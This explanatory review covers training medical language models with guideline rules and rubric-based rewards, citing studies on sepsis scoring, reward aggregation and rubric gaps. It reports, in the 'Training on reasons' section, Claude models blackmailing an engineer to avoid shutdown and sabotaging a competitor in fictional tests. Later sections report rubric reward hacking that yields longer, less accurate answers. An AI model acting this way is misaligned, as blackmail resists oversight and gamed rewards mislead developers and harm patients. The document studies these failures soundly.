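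They applied the definitions to MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, and used templates to write out every step of the calculation. In one example, a 75-year-old man has a SOFA score of 5. The next day his urine output falls to 150 ml, raising his kidney score from 0 to 4 and his total to 9. Doctors suspect an infection, so the correct answer is that he will develop sepsis.

To illustrate exceptions, Staniek and colleagues add a lymphoma, liver disease and treatment that replaces kidney function to the same patient's case. The exceptions, which they took from published studies, set his clotting score to 4, his liver score to 2 and his kidney score to 4, which brings his total to 15 on the first day. The fall in urine output can't raise a kidney score that is already at its maximum, so the total stays at 15 and the correct answer changes to "no sepsis".

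The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters on 15,000 examples and tested it on 3,000 from other patients. They automatically checked whether each step followed from the one before and whether each value matched the patient's record.

The fine-tuned model's steps were almost always valid, and it got the current SOFA total right in 97.9% of cases, compared with 44.1% for Qwen3.6-27B, the best of the untrained models. With the exceptions included, the figures were 97.9% and 40.7%. As Staniek and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favors the fine-tuned model, because the untrained models saw only one worked example and weren't given the exceptions as rules. The results show that 15,000 examples can teach a small model these calculations, but larger models might also be able to follow them with better instructions.

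Predicting sepsis was much harder, because the model had to forecast the next day's measurements, such as urine output, before applying the rule. Learning the definition perfectly doesn't help much when those measurements are hard to forecast. The fine-tuned model got the next day's SOFA total right only 20.3% of the time. Its F1 score for sepsis was 0.254, and adding a dedicated forecasting model raised this to 0.309. XGBoost, a standard prediction method that uses no written reasoning, scored between 0.300 and 0.332.

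An ordinary program would calculate today's score exactly and need no training, and Lu and colleagues also got better results by leaving guideline decisions to code. Training makes more sense when no program will be available at answer time, or when the rule has exceptions that nobody has written down. Staniek and colleagues have such unwritten exceptions in mind. They want a model to learn from physicians' corrections to its answers, but they had no such corrections, so they simulated them.

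### Does the model learn the rule?

Staniek and colleagues also tested the model on diagnosis codes that weren't in its training data. They invented exceptions under which, for example, any of several lung disease codes sets the lung score to its maximum. The training data included J40, J41 and J42, while J44.9 appeared only in the test. Every step the model wrote for the SOFA totals was valid, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned the pattern and not just memorised codes.

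The model may have learned a much simpler pattern, however. In the list, every lung code starts with J, every kidney code with N, every clotting code with D, every liver code with K and every heart code with I, so a model could get every case right by reading only the first letter. A better test would include K35, the code for appendicitis, which is not a liver condition.

Vashishtha and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by changing the structure of the problem. They trained models on short programs with if-else conditions and a hidden value, then tested them on other kinds of program. They fine-tuned one group on a stronger model's reasoning and trained the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded exactly correct answers. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

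| Test programs | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else programs | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden values | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Fine-tuning helped most on familiar programs and slightly hurt performance on loops. On unfamiliar problems, the fine-tuned models often took shortcuts, such as assuming a hidden value instead of working it out. Reinforcement learning carried over better, including to mathematical word problems, and the models followed the three steps even when they made arithmetic mistakes. But 8.1% is still a very low score, so this is evidence of some transfer, not mastery. It supports following fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, as MedGuideX does.

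The way an example presents the rule also matters. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-4B separately on four types of question, all written from the same cancer guideline recommendations. The best type was the extended matching question, in which several similar patients share one list of possible answers. For instance, a question could describe three people with unexplained weight loss: a 67-year-old with back pain, a 58-year-old with back pain and a 42-year-old with abdominal pain. The model would have to match the first to an urgent CT scan, the second to a review and the third to a stool test for bowel cancer.

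On 1,992 cancer staging cases, extended matching questions raised accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%. The next best type, short-answer questions, reached 62.7%, or about 42 fewer correct answers. The share of cases with both a correct answer and a correct rationale rose from 50.7% to 59.6%, compared with 55.1% for the next best type. The advantage is modest but consistent with the idea behind using counterfactuals, that a model learns a condition better when it must distinguish cases that differ in that condition.

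### Training on reasons

Explaining why a rule exists may help a model apply it in new situations. The best evidence comes from rules about an AI's own behaviour. In fictional tests, some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competitor's work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. The model misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average.

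They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always declined to do the wrong thing. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used similar situations but generated the answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the AI's role and oppose deception, which they removed before training. These answers discussed the ethics of the choice more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

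In a third set of examples, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. To make them, the researchers divided Claude's constitution into sections. For each section, a model wrote a difficult situation, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit the section. Training on about 3 million tokens (word pieces) of this advice worked as well as the best training on test-like situations, the largest version of which used about 85 million. It also led to better behaviour on a broader set of tests. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

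Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. The evidence is good, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the principles. The answers with reasons were also better in other respects, and rewriting could have improved them in ways unrelated to the principles. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

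Their results also show how training on test-like cases can mislead developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on test-like cases. A developer who uses the same templates to generate both training and test questions for a medical rule could be misled in the same way.

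For a rule library, this suggests adding the reason for a rule to the generated examples. MedGuideX's examples follow the path through the code: the kidney filtration rate is 27, 27 is below 30, so avoid metformin. An example could add that damaged kidneys clear the drug slowly, so it can build up to dangerous levels. This might help a model recognise the danger when someone describes failing kidneys without giving a number. It won't teach the threshold, because that explanation doesn't imply 30 rather than 35, so the model still needs examples on both sides of the limit.

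Developers can test for both kinds of learning. To check whether the model has learned the age limit, they can test it on patients just above and below that limit, described in wording that never appeared in training. To check whether it can apply a rule it hasn't memorised, they can put an invented rule with a different age limit in the prompt and see whether its answers change at the new limit.

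## Using rules as rewards in reinforcement learning

MedGuideX could reward its model with a 1 or 0 because each generated question had one correct answer. Most requests for advice have no single correct answer, so a judge or checker marks the response against several criteria, and the developer has to combine the verdicts into one number. This step, called aggregation, can change what the model learns even when the criteria stay the same.

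The usual formula is the one HealthBench uses for scoring:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total positive weight

Suppose an answer meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points, has a fault worth −4, and could have earned 10 points. Its reward is (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.4. Some developers raise any negative result to zero. A dangerous answer scoring −0.8 and a poor one scoring −0.1 then get the same reward, so GRPO can't train the model to prefer the poor one.

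### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with rubrics in place of correct answers, and much of the later work builds on their method. GPT-4o wrote a rubric from a reference answer for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric labels both the formula and the lower dose "essential", and the reason for the lower dose "important".

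"Rubrics as Rewards" compares two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall. On HealthBench, models trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that had no rubric.

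A smaller experiment used 3,500 of HealthBench's own prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. Each judge in the table gave one overall score.

| What the model learned from | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4 |
| Judge with no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge with a model-written rubric | 32.0 |
| Judge with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
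| Judge with a physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as those written by physicians when the model had a reference answer to work from. This is encouraging for rule libraries, which could supply expert content much as the reference answers did. However, GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning GPT-4o mini's particular scoring tendencies.

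The weights made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are bad at predicting which ones matter. Confusion about whether a criterion counts for or against an answer may also contribute. They say they word each pitfall as avoiding a mistake, but the one in the bicarbonate rubric describes the mistake itself, that the answer "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. If a program gave this criterion a positive weight, the model would earn points for leaving out the warning. A rule record should therefore state whether meeting a criterion is good or bad.

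### When minor criteria outweigh a critical one

Suppose the rubric for the question about the 67-year-old father totals 13 points. Its one critical criterion, advising the user to ask the doctor about an urgent CT scan, is worth 5 points. Four minor criteria are worth 2 points each: see the doctor soon, write down when the symptoms began, bring a list of medicines, and keep a record of his weight.

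With a weighted sum, an answer that misses the critical criterion can make up the points by meeting minor ones. A hard gate prevents this by setting that answer's reward to zero. Another option is to group the criteria and award a group's points only when an answer meets every criterion in it. Here, the scan and seeing the doctor soon form one group worth 7 points, and the three ways to prepare for the appointment form another worth 6.

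| What the answer includes | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four minor points but no scan | 8/13 | 0 | 6/13 |
| The scan and seeing the doctor soon | 7/13 | 7/13 | 7/13 |
| The scan and a list of medicines | 7/13 | 7/13 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, training would favour the answer that never mentions a scan. Using groups ranks the second answer above it, but gives the third answer a score of zero, even though it contains the most important advice. Putting the scan in a group by itself wouldn't help, since the four minor points together would still be worth 8 and the scan would be worth only 5. Groups work well only if their members belong together and the important groups have enough weight.

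Groups also change how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose the model recommends the scan in 20% of its answers and seeing the doctor soon in 90%, independently of each other. With the weighted sum, adding the scan to an answer always raises the reward by 5/13, and adding the doctor's visit always raises it by 2/13. With the groups, adding either one raises the reward by 7/13, but only if the answer already includes the other. The average gain is then 6.3/13 for the scan and 1.4/13 for the visit, so the groups strengthen the incentive to add the advice the model usually omits.

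### Hard gates and softer versions

Yu and colleagues use a hard gate when training on image questions. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar veto for rules against reward hacking, in which one violation reduces the whole reward to zero. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, uses a narrower gate, in which breaking a non-negotiable criterion brings a penalty score only for the part of the rubric that contains it.

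A gate, which gives zero reward to any answer that fails an essential criterion, magnifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. If there are three essential criteria and the judge independently fails each one by mistake 10% of the time, 27% of the answers that meet all three will get zero. Gates can also give every answer in a group zero, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, compared hard gates with a softer method called GEAR. They were concerned about criteria that should count only when another criterion holds. For example, an answer shouldn't earn full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. A model first marks these dependencies in each rubric. When a prerequisite seems unmet, GEAR reduces the credit for the criterion that depends on it:

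adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here p is the judge's probability that the answer meets the dependent criterion, q is the probability that it meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. If p is 0.9, q is 0.25 and the prerequisite is strong, the credit falls from 0.9 to 0.36. A gate that requires q to be at least 0.5 would reduce the credit to 0.

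On 500 HealthBench conversations, a model scored 62.9 when trained with GEAR, 56.7 with the weighted sum and 54.6 with hard gates. The order was the same on two other benchmarks and with a second model. This is good evidence against turning every dependency into a gate, but weaker evidence against a veto for a single dangerous error, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, because Lv and colleagues gated ordinary prerequisites. A sensible compromise is to keep hard gates for a few severe errors that a checker can detect reliably.

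### Equal weights and unequal influence

Some developers use the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They subtract the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes", so a confident judge gives a score far from zero. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that criteria with equal weights can then have unequal influence. If meeting a clear criterion raises the judge's score by 30 on average and meeting a vague one raises it by 10, the clear criterion has three times as much effect on the reward, even though both have the same weight.

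Fan and colleagues used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have, to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same average effect. This made the rankings worse. With a Mistral-7B judge, the share of answer groups in the correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling also magnifies the noise in criteria that are hard for the judge. Yes-or-no verdicts put only 31.4% of groups in the correct order, since they produce many ties.

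Fan and colleagues clip extreme scores using limits calculated from each group of answers. This produced the best rankings of any method they compared. Even with clipping, vague criteria have less influence than clear ones, so a critical rule needs precise wording as well as a high weight.

Another approach keeps some of the detail that is lost in a single total score. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups criteria from different prompts by the ability they test and gives extra credit for progress on the model's weakest ability.

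### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the best evidence on how the weighted sum can go wrong. The researchers used the sum as the reward to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts whose rubrics mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

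Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the model had improved. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long answer.

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, changes the rubric before training begins. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that makes the whole group fail. The judge gives one verdict per group. With ProRubric, coverage reached 35.0 and appropriateness 36.8. The answer about the baby was roughly half as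 long and met both criteria.

The researchers also found a way to detect bad incentives before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
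| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, a model could delete its most important advice, mention one extra item and still get a higher score. ProRubric penalizes unnecessary tests, but its penalty for deleting the key advice is only about twice the effect of harmless rewording on the score. Any developer with a judge and a few hundred answers could run this check without training a model.

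### What explains the loss

The researchers repeated the training with other changes to find out why appropriateness fell. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. A KL penalty penalizes differences between the model and its starting version.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
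| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight for critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, moderate KL penalty | 30.5 | 48.0 |

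Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length doesn't explain the loss of appropriateness. The strong KL penalty recovered most of it, but the small gain in coverage shows that it did so mainly by preventing the model from learning. ProRubric with a moderate penalty may be the best compromise in the table, because it kept more of the coverage with almost the same appropriateness.

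The loss also appeared with a second judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge for the main results, agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). GPT-5.6 Luna, from another company, gave lower scores but also ranked the untrained model first, at 33.7, followed by ProRubric at 20.3 and the weighted sum at 14.4. Both judges also preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained with the weighted sum in pairwise comparisons without a rubric.

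In the researchers' experiments, gaps in the rubric mattered about as much as aggregation, which they conclude is the weak point of rubric-based training. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third, but most of the loss remained under every form of aggregation they tried. Adding one criterion to the weighted sum, that the answer should address the question and suit the user, recovered 8.2 points.

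There is also little evidence that ProRubric's groups are better than one overall score. The overall score did just as well, or slightly better with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, and it doesn't require anyone to rewrite the rubric. But it doesn't show which rule an answer broke, so it is harder to trace a bad reward back to a rule record.

Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the specific requirements. They also note that ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so a model can gain by adding more material. After training with ProRubric, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before. Without a rubric, the two judges disagreed about whether these answers were better than the untrained model's.

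Ordinary fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate the highest-scoring of six sample answers to each prompt, produced the most appropriate answers. The model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But its score on MedQA's medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric's stayed at about 65. In the 8-billion-parameter versions, the fine-tuned model also lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science, while ProRubric gained 7. A developer who mainly wants appropriate medical advice and has good answers to imitate should still try fine-tuning first, but test the model's medical knowledge afterwards.

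Training with the weighted sum lowered scores on a separate set of general appropriateness criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In a repeat of the medical training, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Developers should therefore keep some expert criteria out of the reward and check the model against them from the start of training.

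### Rubrics from research papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used research papers to train a model to plan research. A language model wrote several examples from each paper, each with a research goal, a rubric for judging plans and a reference plan. A second model kept the ten best criteria in each rubric and picked the best example from each paper. The set built from machine-learning papers had 6,872 training goals, and the researchers built similar sets from medical papers and preprints in eight other subject areas.

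During training, Qwen3-30B wrote a plan after seeing only the goal. A frozen copy of the model graded the plan using the rubric and the reference plan. For each criterion, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justifying its choices and avoiding unnecessary cost, and listed any that it broke. The plan met the criterion only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or had the wrong format.

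The rubrics from the papers and the general guidelines were both important to the grading. In tests with a smaller model, the full method raised the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 29.7%, as judged by Claude 4 Sonnet. The share was 20.9% without the rubrics and 19.8% without the guidelines. Fine-tuning on the reference plans lowered it from 12.0% to 3.4%. These plans were vague summaries that met only 24.1% of the criteria, which may be why imitation failed here but raised appropriateness in medicine.

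Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals, spending 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They also judged 84% of the rubric criteria to be necessary for a good plan. This is stronger evidence than most studies of rubric training offer, because the experts played no part in the reward.

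However, the experts preferred the trained model's plans only 36% of the time for feasibility and 44% for clarity. The grader was bad at detecting unnecessary cost and complexity. Its scores for avoiding them kept rising during training, while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

The evidence is weaker in fields other than machine learning, because only language models assessed the plans there. Their assessments showed relative improvements of 12–22%, but in machine learning, where experts also assessed plans, the models' majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts' (kappa 0.297). Nobody carried out any of the plans, so it is unknown whether they would lead to better research.

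Rubrics taken from papers can also reward copying the original method. In one example, the goal was to improve the instructions that language models use to operate software tools. The rubric reasonably requires the method to work for many tools, but it also requires trial and error, which isn't part of the stated goal. A good plan that took another approach would lose a point. When extracting criteria from a paper, developers should separate what any solution needs from what the paper's method happened to use.

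### Expert-guided rubrics in finance

Researchers at Vanguard, an investment company, tried to turn a small amount of expert time into a reward for a search system. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to reword questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria:

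- keeps the meaning of the question (35% of the score);
- keeps the important names, numbers and dates (25%);
- adds terms that make the search more specific (25%);
- is a clean, single-line query (15%).

A judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. The reward combines this rubric score with a score for the documents found. The rubric score's share of the reward was 15%, 30% or 45%, depending on the run.

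The researchers wanted a detailed reward so that fewer groups would be useless for GRPO. If the reward is only 1 for success and 0 for failure, the chance that every answer in a group gets the same reward is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

where p is the chance that one answer succeeds and G is the number of answers in the group. With a 10% chance of success and eight answers, 43% of groups teach the model nothing. In the experiment, only 6.5% of groups had any variation with a pass-or-fail reward. A detailed retrieval score raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric brought it to about 44%.

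The table shows how often one of the first three documents contained the answer.

| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Original question, not reworded | 71.9 |
| Trained with a pass-or-fail reward | 68.0 |
| Trained with a detailed retrieval score | 71.9 |
| Trained with the retrieval score and the expert rubric | 73.6–74.0 |

The detailed retrieval score gave the model much more to learn from, but the result was no better than leaving the question unchanged. The rubric seems to have provided useful guidance that the score lacked. Changing the rubric's share of the reward hardly affected the result, so that share doesn't need careful tuning.

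Bansal and colleagues report an improvement of up to 6%, measured in percentage points over the pass-or-fail reward. But that reward made the search worse than not rewording the question, and the gain over the original question was only about 2 points. The experiment also didn't include a rubric written without experts, so it can't show how much the experts' 100 grades contributed.

The larger problem is that the experiment tested general knowledge instead of finance. It used Natural Questions, a public set of questions with known answers. The retrieval score checks whether each document contains the known answer, but a company searching its own financial documents often won't have known answers to check against. The study shows that a small expert rubric can improve a reward, but the approach still needs to be tested on financial questions, with financial experts judging the results.

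## Measuring what the rules leave out

Changing how a reward combines its criteria can't make up for a missing criterion, so developers need to know what their library lacks. "Coverage" can mean three things. Case coverage is the share of cases to which at least one rule applies. Branch coverage is the share of paths through the rules that a set of cases follows; the pancreatic cancer rule has five such paths. Error coverage is the share of possible kinds of error that some rule would catch.

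Consider an invented library of 40 rules about when to refer people for cancer tests, and 200 questions from people with worrying symptoms.

| What the developer counts | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an applicable rule | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Branches that the questions exercise | 96 of 160 | 60% |
| Kinds of error that some rule would catch | 3 of 13 | 23% |

The rules would catch an answer that omits a necessary scan, delays it or recommends one unnecessarily. But they don't cover drug doses, so an answer that recommends the right scan and a dangerous amount of paracetamol gets full marks. A developer who looked only at the first row would think the library was nearly complete.

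A program can count cases and branches, but to measure error coverage, someone has to put errors into answers and see whether the scores change. Low branch coverage mostly means that mistakes in the rules could go unnoticed, as in the NICE conversion study. The developer can fix this by generating patients for the unused branches.

### Thirteen kinds of medical error

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for three medical benchmarks. They drew up a list of 13 error types from earlier research and revised it with a panel of clinicians. OpenAI's o3 then answered the benchmark questions. For each answer, two models independently judged which error types would fit. A dosage error, for example, fits only an answer that mentions a drug. If both models agreed that a type fit, another model inserted one error of that type and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

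A program checked that each edit was small enough for its type. A judge then checked that the intended error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read naturally. The researchers retried each failed edit once and discarded it if it failed again.

In one pair, the original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection. The altered answer suggested aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children.

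Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. They disagreed most about invented evidence, unjustified certainty, extra diagnoses and needless urgency, errors that may not change what a doctor does.

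The researchers scored both versions of every answer with each benchmark's own rubrics and judge. They summarised the results with a paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher plus half the share of ties. A rubric that always gave the original a higher score would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
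|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500 conversations) | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench (cases from online consultations) | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because it averages only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. When the altered answer scored higher, noise in the judging was probably often the cause. When the same judge graded the HealthBench pairs again on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of them.

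The next table shows HealthBench results by error type. The third column shows how often the inserted error was unrelated to any criterion written for that question, according to a majority of three language models. The last column shows how often reviewers judged that the error could change diagnosis or management, out of 18 reviews per type.

| Error | Original scored higher | No relevant criterion | Reviewers: could change care |
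|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 73% | 24% | 100% |
| Recommends the wrong treatment | 61% | 45% | 94% |
| Recommends a contraindicated drug | 57% | 47% | 94% |
| Urges emergency care needlessly | 47% | 47% | 72% |
| Omits a critical step | 34% | 35% | 94% |
| Gives the wrong diagnosis | 31% | 41% | 78% |
| Applies a finding too broadly | 20% | 64% | 67% |
| Gives the wrong dose | 20% | 72% | 100% |
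| Adds an unsupported diagnosis | 19% | 80% | 72% |
| Invents a study or guideline | 19% | 95% | 50% |
| Is too certain | 18% | 79% | 67% |
| Gives the wrong threshold | 16% | 88% | 100% |

The thirteenth type, failing to ask for needed information, had only six pairs, too few to support a conclusion. The rubrics caught the error in most pairs for only three types. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the types they caught least often, although every reviewer who saw one thought it could change the patient's care.

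Missing criteria explain much of this. Every HealthBench question has a rubric, so case coverage is complete, but 66% of the inserted errors fell under no question-specific criterion. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that a question about chest pain needs a criterion about urgency, but it is much harder to foresee that an answer will give the wrong dose of a particular drug.

The overall scores depend on the mix of errors. Invented evidence can be added to almost any answer, so it accounts for 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs. Reviewers were split on whether it matters. A mix closer to the errors models actually make could raise or lower the scores. The results for each error type are more useful to a developer, and the types had a similar order of difficulty on LiveMedBench.

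A better judge helps only a little. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 0.608, GLM 5.2 scored 0.619 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.656. Ties remained the most common result for all three.

### Specific and general criteria

One way to address these gaps is to add general criteria such as "the medical facts are accurate", which in principle cover every error, but the judge then has to know the facts. A specific criterion, such as "gives a maximum of 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours", gives the judge the relevant fact but covers only that fact.

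Farrow and colleagues compared general criteria with detailed rubrics on 490 answer pairs from MedHallu, a collection of medical questions with one correct and one false answer each. With 12 general criteria, the small judge Qwen3-14B had a paired AUROC of 0.583 and GPT-4.1 had 0.794. Detailed rubrics generated by RubricHub helped the weaker judge far more, raising Qwen3-14B to 0.785 and GPT-4.1 to 0.826. On the hardest questions, removing the criteria that check specific facts raised GPT-4.1's rate of ties from 4% to 39%.

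However, more specific rubrics aren't always better. GPT-4.1 did worse with rubrics of intermediate detail (0.669) than with the 12 general criteria. The detailed rubrics also had an unusual advantage, because the model that wrote them was given most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A simple program that only checked whether the abstract supported an answer did almost as well.

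On HealthBench, the researchers also calculated the AUROC for single criteria. For errors in numbers, only specific criteria did clearly better than chance. For wrong thresholds, relevant specific criteria scored 0.638 and general ones 0.501 (chance is 0.5). For wrong treatments, specific criteria scored 0.677 and general ones 0.667. General criteria are therefore a reasonable fallback for detecting bad treatment advice, but they are little help in detecting wrong numbers.

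Adding criteria indiscriminately doesn't help either. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but their AUROC was no higher, because the extra criteria also broke ties in favour of the altered answer.

A rule library could do better than a rubric written in advance, since it can hold a dose range for every common drug. But this works only if the system looks up rules for the drugs in the answer as well as those in the prompt. A system that selects rules once per prompt, as described earlier, would miss the dose range for a drug that only the answer mentions. The second lookup has to run for every answer, which takes more compute, but a program can check the numbers.

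### What the gaps do during training

A benchmark with gaps scores some wrong answers too high, and training against the same gaps can make answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. They wanted to separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

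Three frontier models graded the same answers against the same rubrics to check the training judge for mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only one part of a compound criterion or only implied a claim.

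To find gaps in the rubrics, the researchers compared the original and trained models' answers to 500 prompts, using the run with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the three frontier models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they chose the original model's answer on 78.4%.

They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The table shows how the average ratings on the RubricHub prompts and on HealthBench changed after training. HealthBench was not used in training.

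| Quality | RubricHub prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding content much more than they penalised faults. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

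For a given prompt, versions of the model that met more inclusion criteria also made more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. Their answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults (22.5%), and the researchers say the milder results there are consistent with that. The weighting can't explain the ratings in the table, because the same trained model wrote both sets of answers and the raters saw no rubric. The difference in ratings more likely comes from the kind of question, since the model's HealthBench answers grew much less.

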